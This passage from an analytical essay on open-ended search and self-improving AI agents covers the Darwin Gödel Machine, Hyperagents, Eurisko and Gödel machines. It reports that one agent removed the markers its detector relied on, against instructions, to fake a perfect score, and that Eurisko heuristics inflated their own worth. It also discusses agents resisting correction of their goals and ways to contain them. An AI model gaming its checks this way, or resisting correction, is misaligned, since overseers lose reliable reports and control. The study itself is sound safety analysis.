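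The judge did much worse on the choices that an exploring system would have to make. Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of real theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The judge put the real theorem first in 45 percent of groups, against 26 percent for a random pick. For definitions its score was 0.549, barely above chance. A new definition is a stepping stone, and mathematicians seem to value it for the theorems it later makes possible. Usage figures predicted their choices better than the judge did (0.677), but those figures do not exist when someone writes the definition. Today's stronger models may do better.

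### Frozen standards and inherited taste

A model whose weights do not change applies the same standard throughout a run. OMNI's Crafter experiments also stored the model's answers and reused them across runs, so the same question always got the same answer. But the question changes as the agent learns. If the agent is best at collecting three pieces of wood, the program labels that task interesting, and the model may call collecting one piece boring. If the agent learns the tasks in the other order, the labels can swap. The learning-progress measure also gives less weight to tasks the agent has mastered. No task keeps a fixed rank throughout the run, so the strong charge fails against OMNI, as it did against novelty search. The middle charge, that something fixed beforehand limits the search, still holds, because the way the model judges a history never changes.

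Past human taste largely sets the limits of the search. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that OMNI in effect selects for what a human would want to learn next, which need not be what helps an artificial learner make progress. They doubt that current language models have a notion of interestingness that would suit every intelligent system, and they expect real autonomy to require recognizing promising directions that human intuition has not yet reached. This objection matters most when the goal is to go beyond human knowledge. ASAL's developers want worlds that stay interesting to a human observer, so a human standard suits their goal.

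People have inherited tastes as well, but Picbreeder had many people with conflicting preferences, and a picture survived if any one of them liked it. A single model consulted thousands of times has one taste. Gangloff's results suggest that little may be lost on average. One set of weights shared by the three kinds of selection kept 91 to 99 percent of what was predictable about each, and the differences between individual authors' tastes were stable but small. But an average is the wrong test for stepping stones. If 99 visitors in 100 pass over a crescent and one breeds from it, the crescent still has descendants, whereas a judge that reproduces the majority view would discard it.

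### Gaming the judge

Goodhart's law applies to judges as well as formulas, and Zhang and colleagues expect their own model to develop pathologies once something optimizes against it. In the general pattern that *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes, developers cannot observe their true objective, so they train on a proxy for it, such as a model's ratings. High ratings go with real quality early in training, but later the system may shift toward outputs that get the highest ratings and are worse by the true objective.

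There is evidence for this from language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which optimizing against an imperfect learned judge eventually lowered performance as measured by a stronger judge. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that, in a small experiment with legal questions, a model learned to look competent by declining to commit itself, but became less useful. The score the experimenters built to detect this also rose.

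A judge's errors matter more the harder an open-ended system optimizes for its approval. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 tasks, of which 10 are interesting. The judge passes all 10, along with 1 percent of the 990 dull ones, or about 10 more. It has judged 99 percent of the tasks correctly, but half of those it passed are dull. If someone then trains the generator to write more tasks like those that passed, about half of its next 1,000 will be dull tasks of the kind the judge mistakes for interesting. The judge will pass nearly all 1,000, and its accuracy will fall to about 50 percent although the judge has not changed.

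OMNI's test in Crafter put almost no pressure of this kind on the judge, because the list of tasks was fixed and the agent earned its reward for completing them, however the judge rated them. ASAL puts more pressure on its judge, since picking the highest-scoring of 262,144 rules favors any rule whose score is too high. Gangloff's study put none on its judge, because mathematicians wrote the theorems without the judge in mind. His figures are therefore little evidence of how it would rate theorems written to score well.

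Defenders can say that a judge with broad taste is harder to game than a formula such as distance from the exit, because a task can be interesting in many ways but a robot can reach the exit in only one position. This helps against the strong charge, since such a judge doesn't direct the search toward a single endpoint. Broad taste offers less protection against gaming. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimizing any signal with finitely many dimensions must neglect the qualities that the signal leaves out. A broader judge leaves out less, but the same paper concludes from earlier work that the gap between a proxy and true quality widens with optimization pressure, whatever the optimizer intends.

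Zhang and colleagues propose retraining the judge on fresh human ratings as often as necessary, which they call open-endedness with human feedback, but they did not test it. Retraining can correct an error only after a person has noticed it, and in the example above, half of the generator's output consists of tasks that fool the judge after just one round. Retraining also moves part of the standard from the model to the human raters, whose tastes can change during the run, as those of Picbreeder's visitors did.

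## Systems that revise their own criteria

Letting a system change its own criterion, to avoid the fixed criterion of a frozen judge, leads to a regress. Suppose a search ranks robots by how close they stop to the exit and then switches to ranking them by novelty. A random switch would be arbitrary. But if it switched because robots bred for novelty solved more mazes, then solving more mazes was already a higher-level criterion. The program may be able to change that criterion too, but something must then decide when to change it, and the same question arises.

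Most self-improving systems stop the regress of criteria by keeping some part fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the improvement procedure editable but keeps the evaluation fixed. Alternatively, a rule can govern its own replacement, selection can come from the outside world, or several rules can be used to evaluate one another, with none ranked above the others.

### A utility function that governs its own replacement

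Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, specifies a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

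utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing to search

When the machine finds such a pair, it makes the rewrite. The right-hand side includes any better rewrites that the searcher might find later, so the machine does not take a small gain if waiting would lead to a larger one. A rewrite can also replace the proof searcher. Schmidhuber argues that this collapses all the levels of the regress into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful already covers the later rewrites it leads to.

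The machine may even rewrite its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. Suppose the function rewards reaching the exit of a maze. The machine could adopt novelty as its working score if it proved that this would bring a robot to the exit sooner, but only as a means of reaching the exit. The initial utility function therefore constrains every later one, so a critic can fairly call it a fixed objective, though it is not hidden.

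The proof requirement also limits the machine. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to pass up any improvement that it cannot prove to be one. In an unfamiliar maze, it may have no axioms from which to prove that novelty works. The machine is free to rewrite everything, but it may not keep doing so. Schmidhuber notes that if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action forever, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

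An agent that can edit its goals may not protect them in this way. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the switch. The table adds invented numbers, assuming that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per move by playing well and would earn 0.1 under the original utility function if it stopped caring about chess.

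| How the agent evaluates the switch | Value of keeping its function | Value of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the new function | 0.6 | 1 | It switches |
| By the current function, assuming it will play as before | 0.6 | 0.6 | It is indifferent and may switch by accident |
| By the current function, predicting how it will play afterwards | 0.6 | 0.1 | It keeps its function |

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proved that an agent that changes itself only for a strict gain will not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues then proved a stronger result for agents that evaluate the switch as in the last row. Such an agent's later behavior remains optimal by its original utility function, whatever changes it makes to itself and however it breaks ties. The proof assumes that the agent knows what each change to itself will do.

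### Evolving the scoring rule

Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, let the criterion evolve along with the solutions. Their program keeps a population of 200 maze-robot controllers and another of 200 objective functions. Each objective function is a pair of weights between 0 and 1, written [a, b], which scores a controller as

a / (distance from the goal) + b × (novelty of its end point)

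The program scores every controller with all 200 functions and uses the highest result as its fitness.

The functions then needed scores of their own. Sipper and colleagues first favored functions whose scores agreed with how close the controllers came to the goal, but choosing functions this way led back to the local optimum that traps ordinary objective-based search. In the version that worked, a function scored well if its two weights differed from those of earlier functions. This rule stayed fixed throughout and ignored how the controllers performed.

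They ran each method 500 times on two mazes and counted the runs that reached the goal:

| Method | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal only | 0 | 0 |
| Random search | 9 | 0 |
| Novelty search | 322 | 10 |
| SAFE | 328 | 17 |
| Both weights fixed at 0.5 | 307 | 17 |

SAFE's small lead over novelty search could easily be chance. Its criterion also probably changed less than the design suggests, because the program takes the highest of the 200 scores and neither term can be negative. Suppose a controller stops 20 cells from the goal and has a novelty score of 5. The weights [0.9, 0.2] give it 0.045 + 1 = 1.045, while [0.1, 0.9] give it 0.005 + 4.5 = 4.505, so the program uses the second score. Functions with large weights will therefore nearly always set the fitness, whatever else is in the population.

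In successful runs, the weights a and b averaged about 0.85 and 0.99. Sipper and colleagues take this as evidence that evolution struck a balance between seeking the goal and seeking novelty, but taking the maximum would favor weights near 1 in any case. Fixing both weights at 0.5 ranks controllers exactly as fixing both at 1 would, which may be why that simpler version did about as well.

### An agent that sets its own goals

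A language model can write new goals for itself in plain words. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In each run, the agent proposes a task and solves it by writing and running code. It can also save notes to a file for later runs to read. Its standing instructions (the system prompt) are to be curious, explore the files around it and record its progress.

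The agent was very good at solving the tasks it set itself but chose them poorly. Over many runs without a user, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, a temperature converter and several programs that test for perfect or square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues note that such exercises are common in the model's training data. If the agent forgot to record a finished task, it often proposed the same one again. The tasks varied most when the prompt encouraged it to store each task with its action and outcome. It looked through its files only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more novelty, the next run's tasks improved, but the agent did not save the advice and soon lost it.

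These are qualitative observations of one small model, and stronger models would probably repeat themselves less. But any model would have the same arrangement, in which the agent changes its goals from run to run while the prompt and weights that produce them stay fixed. This agent was also badly placed to revise them because it did not recognize the source code it was reading as its own. It could answer questions about that code only when they described the agent in the third person.

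Nachkov and colleagues acknowledge that "there is no absolute open-endedness" and aim for agents whose behavior only appears unbounded. They propose training models to choose better tasks, as developers have trained them to reason. Someone would then have to decide which task choices to reward.

### Selection without a stated criterion

Tierra's self-copying programs can evolve new ways of copying. Which ways succeed depends on what the other programs do, and no rule scores this criterion. Sipper and colleagues describe nature's criterion as implicit and changing, and suggest that it amounts to survivability. The regress stops here because an organism that starves dies whether or not a rule requires it.

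Users can also do the selecting. On Picbreeder, visitors followed their own tastes, while the site's rule was to keep what they published. A company that keeps whichever version of its product people use most has a similar rule, which stays the same as its customers' tastes change. The rule doesn't determine which version people will use most next year, but it prevents the company from keeping a promising version that nobody uses yet.

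Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that social systems "merely decentralize" the problem of interestingness, since an agent that rates another agent's work still has to judge where that work might lead. This is a good objection to groups of agents that evaluate one another, but a weaker one to Tierra, whose programs copy themselves without estimating anything. Herrmann and Schmidhuber add that we can view a whole coevolving ecosystem as one large agent in a loop with itself. But a critic would still have to name a criterion that this large agent keeps while its parts change.

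### Rules that judge one another

A system can also use some of its rules to correct others. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes a program that did this on problems such as designing fleets for a naval war game and finding new circuits. Its heuristics, or rules of thumb, determined what to try next, and each had a number for its worth. They could also create, modify and delete one another.

Sometimes this worked well. One heuristic was to generalize anything that had often succeeded, so the program loosened a successful heuristic by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never turned out to be. The program deleted the new version and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against changing "and" to "or" in such conditions. It applied these only some of the time and recorded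 how they did. The one about "and" and "or" survived, along with a variant of another.

Eurisko sometimes failed in odd ways. One new heuristic quickly reached a worth of nearly 999, the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Heuristics could raise their own worth without doing anything useful because they had access to all the code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. He finally put a small part of the program where they could not modify it. Another heuristic was a rule that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. It was itself machine-made, and the program happened to delete it early.

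Philosophers have debated a similar arrangement in science. Sankey (1996), in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism*, examines a dispute between Larry Laudan and John Worrall. Laudan proposed a "reticulated" (network-like) model, in which facts, methods and aims can each give scientists reason to revise the others. For example, discovering that patients often improve after taking a placebo gave medical researchers a reason to test drugs against placebos. Learning that no available method can reach an aim may likewise be a reason to drop it. On the traditional view, by contrast, shared methods settle disputes about facts and shared aims settle disputes about methods, but nothing settles disputes about aims.

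Worrall objects that if every principle can change, we can say only that science has progressed by the standards we happen to hold now. Laudan replies that a standard is not justified merely because scientists have always used it. He treats a method as a claim about what works for a given aim, and argues that evidence can support one such claim over another. Worrall answers that weighing this evidence requires a further rule, which needs its own justification, so in the end we have to assert some principles without argument.

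Laudan's stopping point is the rule that if one kind of action has consistently promoted an aim and its rivals have not, we should expect it to keep doing better. Sankey concedes that a skeptic can ask for a justification of this rule too. He thinks Laudan can decline to give an ultimate one, since the sciences don't demand it, and he notes that the rule is open to revision because it depends on past experience remaining a good guide. That is a reasonable defense of science, but a critic of open-ended search can point out that every revision in Laudan's picture seems to use this rule. However, the rule is closer to an inductive bias than to an objective, because it favors no method until someone supplies an aim, and a different aim can reverse which method it favors.

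### Whether one rule operates throughout

The regress argument shows that some rule is operating whenever a system changes a criterion for a reason. It does not show that the same rule operates every time, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not show that everyone has the same mother.

Suppose a system has three rules, P, Q and R, and any two of them can replace the third with a new one. On Monday, P and Q replace R. On Tuesday, Q and the new rule replace P. On Wednesday, the two new rules replace Q. Two rules stay in place during each change, but by the end of Wednesday none of the original three is left.

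A critic could point out that the procedure by which two rules replace the third never changed. That is true, but the procedure cannot rank anything until the rules have content, and different starting rules could lead it to the opposite result. The procedure is a boundary, like Python in OMNI-EPIC. The middle charge therefore still applies, since the system can only ever have three rules written in its format, but the strong charge does not.

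The critic can also look back over the run and write a single criterion that fits all of it. Everitt and colleagues show how to do this for any agent that cannot modify itself. Their function gives full utility if the agent's latest action is the one its policy would choose, and zero otherwise, so the agent maximizes it perfectly whatever that policy is. But because this method works for every possible behavior, it can't predict which one will occur, and nobody could have written the function down without already knowing the policy.

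So someone who sees only a system's choices can never rule out a fixed objective. Copying the system can reveal more. A tester could save one copy early in a run and another late, then give both the same archive and the same new candidates. Two copies of novelty search would rank the candidates identically, even though the rankings changed during the run, because only the archive had changed. If the copies disagree, the criterion has changed as well. The tester has to decide beforehand what belongs to the archive and what belongs to the criterion. In SAFE, for example, if the population of weights counts as part of the archive, both copies get the same weights and the disagreement disappears.

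A second experiment could test whether a system revises its criteria for reasons or at random. The tester would start many copies of the system from the same point, then show half of them one body of evidence and the other half another. If the criteria change for reasons, copies shown the same evidence should revise them in similar directions, whereas random changes should make the copies diverge regardless of what they saw.

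The early copy can also evaluate the late criterion, using everything the late copy has learned. A Gödel machine's early copy should always prefer the change, because the machine had to prove the change was preferable before making it. If an early copy rejects the late criterion despite having the same evidence, the system has moved away from its original standard.

### Drift

A system that moves away from its starting criterion may have found a better one, or it may have lost something its designers wanted. Small changes can add up even if each one looks safe. Suppose a system accepts a new criterion only if it gives the same verdict as the current one on at least 95 of 100 test cases. If each replacement reverses a different five verdicts, the twentieth disagrees with the original on all 100. If each reverses five at random, the twentieth agrees with the original on about 56, close to the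 50 expected by chance.

A Gödel machine avoids this because each proof covers later changes, but only for what its utility function measures. Schmidhuber also describes a version that makes any rewrite it can prove does no harm by that measure. If the function doesn't cover how close a robot may come to people, any such rewrite could change that distance.

Protecting the original criterion is risky because the designers may have written the wrong one. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent that judges every change by its current utility function will resist attempts to correct that function. If its designers meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent would have an incentive to modify itself so that it no longer learns.

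As one compromise, the system in the example could also require each new criterion to agree on at least 95 cases with the one from ten versions earlier. Complete reversal would then take at least 155 replacements instead of 20, giving people more time to notice the drift and decide whether they want it.

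## What this means for AI systems that improve themselves

Several research groups have used language models to build agents that rewrite their own code (the software around the model) and keep the versions that work. They usually describe this process as open-ended. If the critics are right that some fixed part always steers such a search, then improvement should level off once that part can't lead to further gains, agents should find ways to game whatever scores them, and the direction of progress should be traceable to a choice someone made.

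### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite helps, and for most practical changes nobody can write such a proof. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test. Each of their agents is a language model inside an ordinary program that supplies its tools and instructions. The language model never changes, but the agent can edit the program. The first agent had only a command line and a crude editor that overwrote whole files. The system then repeats these steps:

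1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement to the parent's code.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt a further 140.
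5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The last step is a minimal criterion. Ranking comes in through the choice of parents, where each agent has the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With three invented agents:

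| Agent | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 percent | 0 | 0.047 | 20 percent |
| B | 40 percent | 1 | 0.134 | 58 percent |
| C | 50 percent | 9 | 0.050 | 22 percent |

Agent A is almost as likely to be chosen as a parent as agent C, which solves far more tasks but already has nine children. Zhang and colleagues call 1/(1 + n) a novelty bonus, but n is just the number of children an agent has, so two childless agents with identical code would both get the full bonus.

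The main test was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real problems in open-source Python projects so that each project's own tests pass. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and $22,000, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of shorter exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full set, a gain nearly a third smaller.

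Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 percent | 38.0 percent |
| Always breeds from the best agent | 39.7 percent | 30.0 percent |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0 percent | 28.0 percent |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23.0 percent | 14.0 percent |

Removing the archive hurt performance most, which is good evidence for stepping stones. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, and a system that bred only from the current best would have dropped both. Three Polyglot runs of the complete system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so its lead there is probably more than luck.

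The scores themselves are now out of date. By late 2025 OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 71.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified with OpenAI's GPT-5, according to *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026). *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses another benchmark, DeepSWE. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra, run at high effort inside a small standard agent, passes 83 percent of the held-out DeepSWE tasks.

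The Darwin Gödel Machine openly optimizes a fixed objective, which is the score on a benchmark chosen before the run. An agent's score doesn't depend on which agents came before it, and it can't exceed 100 percent. The selection rule also prevents an agent with a perfect score from being chosen as a parent. The strong charge of a fixed objective therefore fits this system much better than it fits novelty search, although the archive keeps lower-scoring agents that may lead to better ones later. Zhang and colleagues concede that their system is "tied to a single objective" and suggest evolving the tasks as well.

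### Sharing discoveries and editing the improver

Lineages in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot share improvements, so a useful tool developed in one lineage never reaches the others. Weng and colleagues therefore select two parents at a time and combine their records, including earlier code changes, a failed attempt and its test results. Each parent then modifies itself using the combined records.

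The program also uses a real novelty score. An agent's behavior characterization is the list of benchmark tasks it solves, and its novelty is its average distance from the four agents with the most similar lists. The program ranks agents by performance times the square root of novelty. An agent that solves 60 percent of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while one that solves 30 percent and has a novelty of 0.25 scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the weaker agent ranks higher. But learning to write clearer documentation would not raise an agent's novelty unless the agent also solved different tasks.

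This system scored 71.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3 percent on Polyglot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that produced the same number of agents scored 56.7 and 68.3 percent. The gap between the two systems is better evidence than the rise from a starting score of 20 percent, because Weng and colleagues switched both to a stronger language model partway through. Sharing is a plausible cause of the gap. They identified nine tools that drove the improvements, and the best agent from the pooled system had eight of them, while the best agent from the isolated lineages had five.

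*Hyperagents* removes a different restriction, the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed, handwritten procedure for proposing improvements, which was designed with coding in mind. In the newer system, by some of the same researchers, each agent contains the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes changes, and it can edit both. The initial instruction to the proposing code is only to modify any part of the codebase.

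This version did about as well as the original on Polyglot. It also worked on tasks other than coding. When agents had to predict whether conferences had accepted a research paper, the best ones were right 71 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for a Darwin Gödel Machine adapted to the task by hand. With five runs of each, that difference is not statistically significant. The starting score of zero is also misleading, because the first agent did not give its answers in the required format.

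The better evidence that the system improved its own improver comes from moving it to a new subject, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues let an improver make 50 changes without changing itself. The original improver produced graders with a median accuracy of zero, while improvers that had evolved on paper review and robotics produced graders with 63 percent accuracy. Transferring only the improver worked nearly as well as transferring the whole agent. But the transfer seems to help early progress more than final accuracy. After 200 rounds in which the improver could keep changing, agents that began with the transferred code reached 64 percent and agents that began from scratch reached 61 percent.

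Zhang and colleagues also let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run the agents soon adopted a well-known formula that adds a bonus for options with few tries. Averaged over two tasks, this version scored 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the handwritten rule. None of these differences is significant, and the benchmark still determined what counted as a good agent.

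### Changing the test during the run

In *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026), Li, Wu and colleagues make the benchmark harder as the agents improve. The agents rewrite their own methods for proving theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When the best agent solves more than 30 percent of the current problems, the program can replace problems that every agent has solved. If the best agent solves at least 70 percent of the problems at a given level, the replacements come from the next level up.

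The best agent from this run solved 45.1 percent of 244 held-out problems, compared with 32.0 percent for the best agent from a run whose problems never changed. The comparison favors the run with changing problems, because Li and colleagues tried agents from many points in that run on the held-out problems but only two from the other. One of the agents they tried, from the ninth generation, solved 11.9 percent, slightly less than the agent they started from. The approach is also still far behind Goedel-Architect, a prover whose workflow people designed, which solves 99.2 percent of the same test set.

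Iacob and colleagues go further and let the judges evolve. Their system divides the search into periods. In each period, an AI agent serves as the reviewer and helps to score the coding agents. This reviewer stays the same throughout the period while rival reviewers evolve. At the end, a rival replaces it if the rival agrees more closely with a fixed set of correct verdicts, such as people's decisions to accept or reject code. The system then erases every score that depended on the old reviewer.

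What the five systems can change, and what their designers fixed, compares as follows:

| System | What the system can change | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agents' tools and workflow | Tasks, scoring, parent selection, procedure for proposing changes, language models |
| Group-Evolving Agents | The same, with experience shared between lineages | Tasks, scoring, parent selection, language models |
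| Hyperagents | Also the procedure for proposing changes | Tasks, scoring, parent selection in the main experiments, language models |
| Lean proof agents | Tools, workflow and the current set of problems | Pool of problems, rules for replacing them, proof checker, language models |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Also the reviewers | Verdicts that reviewers must match, scoring program, language models |

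Each design still has a fixed part, but in a different place. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that "every implemented system has some fixed boundary", and according to *VeriEvolve* (2026), even recent systems that revise their evaluators still check each new one against an outside benchmark, a formal verifier, known answers or human judgment. Working systems rely on such checks to avoid an endless series of criteria, each needed to judge the one before.

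Some tasks have no fixed verdict. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), an agent evolves its own checking program for tasks that have no right answer. Over six benchmarks, its answers won 57 to 59 percent of comparisons with the same models' direct answers, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. Most of that gain came from repairing the current answer rather than evolving the checker. A wrong judgment also does more harm here, because it spoils both the current answer and the experience that the agent keeps for later tasks.

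### Plateaus

Zhang and colleagues report that their hyperagents stop improving much within a few hundred rounds, and they suspect that the fixed tasks and scoring are the cause. Iacob and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing their system, whose reviewers evolve, with a rival whose evaluation was frozen. On DeepSWE, the two reached similar scores for the same computing budget, but the rival then found no better agent for the rest of its run, while their system kept improving. On held-out tasks, their final agent passed 82.1 percent and the rival's passed 75.0 percent. The published pass rates are all consistent with 112 trials, which would make the gap about eight trials, so the difference could be partly luck.

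The agents plateaued well below a perfect score, so they had not finished the test. It is harder to tell which fixed part stopped them, since the frozen language model is as likely a cause as the benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the best program from their Darwin Gödel Machine, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.0 to 59.5 percent without any change to the program. Hughes and colleagues likewise attributed AdA's plateau partly to the size of its network. An experimenter could separate the causes by waiting until progress stops, then restarting copies of the run, replacing only the model in some and only the tasks in others.

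### Gaming the score

Zhang and colleagues describe a clear case of gaming in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model sometimes wrote a false record of using a tool instead of using it, and they ran a separate search for agents that would prevent this. Their scoring program detected false records with the help of markers that the agent's code attached to genuine ones. One agent earned a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The detector could then no longer find false records, though the model could still produce them. Another agent made real progress without this trick and scored 1.67 out of 2.

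The agents had no access to the scoring program, which Zhang and colleagues had hidden because agents gamed it more often when they could read it. But the program relied on evidence that the agents produced. Keeping the scoring program fixed is therefore not enough if agents control its evidence. Li and colleagues solve this problem for mathematics. Their fixed program ignores agents' reports of success and rechecks the proof itself in Lean. It also rejects commands that would let an agent substitute an easier theorem.

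Few subjects allow such a check. Models trained to judge research papers tend to favor machine-written work, and Iacob and colleagues counter this by collecting papers that an outgoing reviewer accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewers were equally strict with human and machine-written papers. An outside panel accepted 40.5 percent of the papers from writers guided by these reviewers, compared with 21.8 percent for the baseline, but the panel was also made up of AI agents and could share some of the reviewers' blind spots.

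### Aiming at the Riemann hypothesis

All five systems had targets that a computer could score in small steps. Lehman and Stanley argue that most ambitious objectives do not reveal the steps that lead to them. But in 2026, AI reached some of the most ambitious objectives in mathematics. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is written in Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities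 certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It came from deliberate work on a problem that had been a famous target for more than a century. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The proof refutes the strongest reading of the thesis, that aiming at a remote goal does not work. Defenders can reply that the goal was no longer remote, and they already accept objectives that are one stepping stone away. Generations of mathematicians had wanted to prove the hypothesis and failed, so the difference was evidently that people and machines now had more to work with. The model had learned from the mathematics written since 1859. It also depended on inventions made for other purposes, much as the computer depended on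 vacuum tubes. Engineers first built graphics chips for video games, and the researchers who introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, were working on translation.

So earlier work almost certainly supplied stepping stones, but some of the relevant mathematics grew out of attempts to prove the hypothesis itself. In the 1940s, for example, André Weil proved a version of it for a different kind of number system. Historians could test how much each kind of work contributed by using software to trace a Lean proof back to every theorem it depends on, then looking up why people first proved each one. The history would fit Lehman and Stanley's account if most of the theorems came from unrelated questions, and would count against it if most came from direct attempts on the hypothesis.

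The target also worked differently from the maze score f = b − d. Lean accepts or rejects a finished proof, but does not measure how close a partial proof is. In that respect the hypothesis resembled the exit in novelty search, which the program used only to know when to stop. But a mathematician or a capable model can also reason backward from a goal, by finding an intermediate result that would be enough to prove it and then trying to prove that result. Objective-based search in the maze could not plan in this way, so its failures are poor evidence about agents that can. The 2026 proof suggests that a goal can help guide the search when the searcher understands the subject well enough to work backward.

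The proof was picked out as an example after it succeeded, like the vacuum tube, so a fair test would also count the famous problems that models tried and failed to solve. The defenders' reply also can't be tested if they may call any goal "one stepping stone away" once somebody has reached it. They would need to name in advance some problems that direct effort will not solve for now, then see whether those problems stay unsolved.

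Li and colleagues give a reason to expect a weak searcher to fail when it works directly on hard problems. Their first agent solved almost no competition problems, so nearly every variant would have scored zero on a benchmark made only of such problems, leaving no basis for selecting among them. Starting with easy lemmas fixed this, but only because people had already sorted the problems by difficulty. Nobody can confidently provide that ordering for an unsolved problem.

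### Whether superhuman AI has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. A model trained once on a fixed dataset will eventually stop surprising an observer who has learned that data, whereas a superhuman system should keep producing things that people do not know but can learn. Critics of open-ended AI worry that such a system will be hard to predict and direct, especially if nobody has stated its purpose.

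These positions conflict less than they seem to. Hughes and colleagues' definition requires novelty and learnability for an observer, but it allows an objective. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be new to mathematicians, and they could study it, even though it came from pursuing a stated target. A system that solved one chosen problem after another, with each solution teaching people something, could satisfy the definition for a long time. People would direct it by choosing the problems. The harder case is a system that also chooses its own problems, because its criteria for choosing them would determine the direction of research.

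Stating an objective does not guarantee control either. The agent that disabled the markers had a stated objective and scored perfectly on it. An objective can also include preferences that its designers never examined. The hyperagents that learned to predict conference decisions learned the preferences of past reviewers, including any biases, and Zhang and colleagues warn that optimizing for such data may make the biases worse. Sometimes a system's direction comes partly from a person whom its description leaves out. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eurisko depended heavily on its user to interpret results and discard unproductive heuristics.

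Developers can also control these systems by setting boundaries. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent runs in an isolated environment with a time limit and limited network access, and the archive records every change for people to review. Together, these measures limit the effects of a bad aim without specifying what the agents should aim for. But someone has to foresee what needs restricting, and a faster system may not leave enough time for review. Zhang and colleagues expect such safeguards to come under strain as systems become more capable.

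In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues also suggested giving a system a part that can evaluate and halt the rest but that the system cannot modify. Lenat did something similar when he put a small part of Eurisko where the program could not change it. Such a part would be a fixed criterion in the critics' sense, and it would rule out some changes that might have been improvements. It would also have to judge agents by evidence they cannot alter. Otherwise they could avoid detection, as one agent did by removing the markers its detector relied on.
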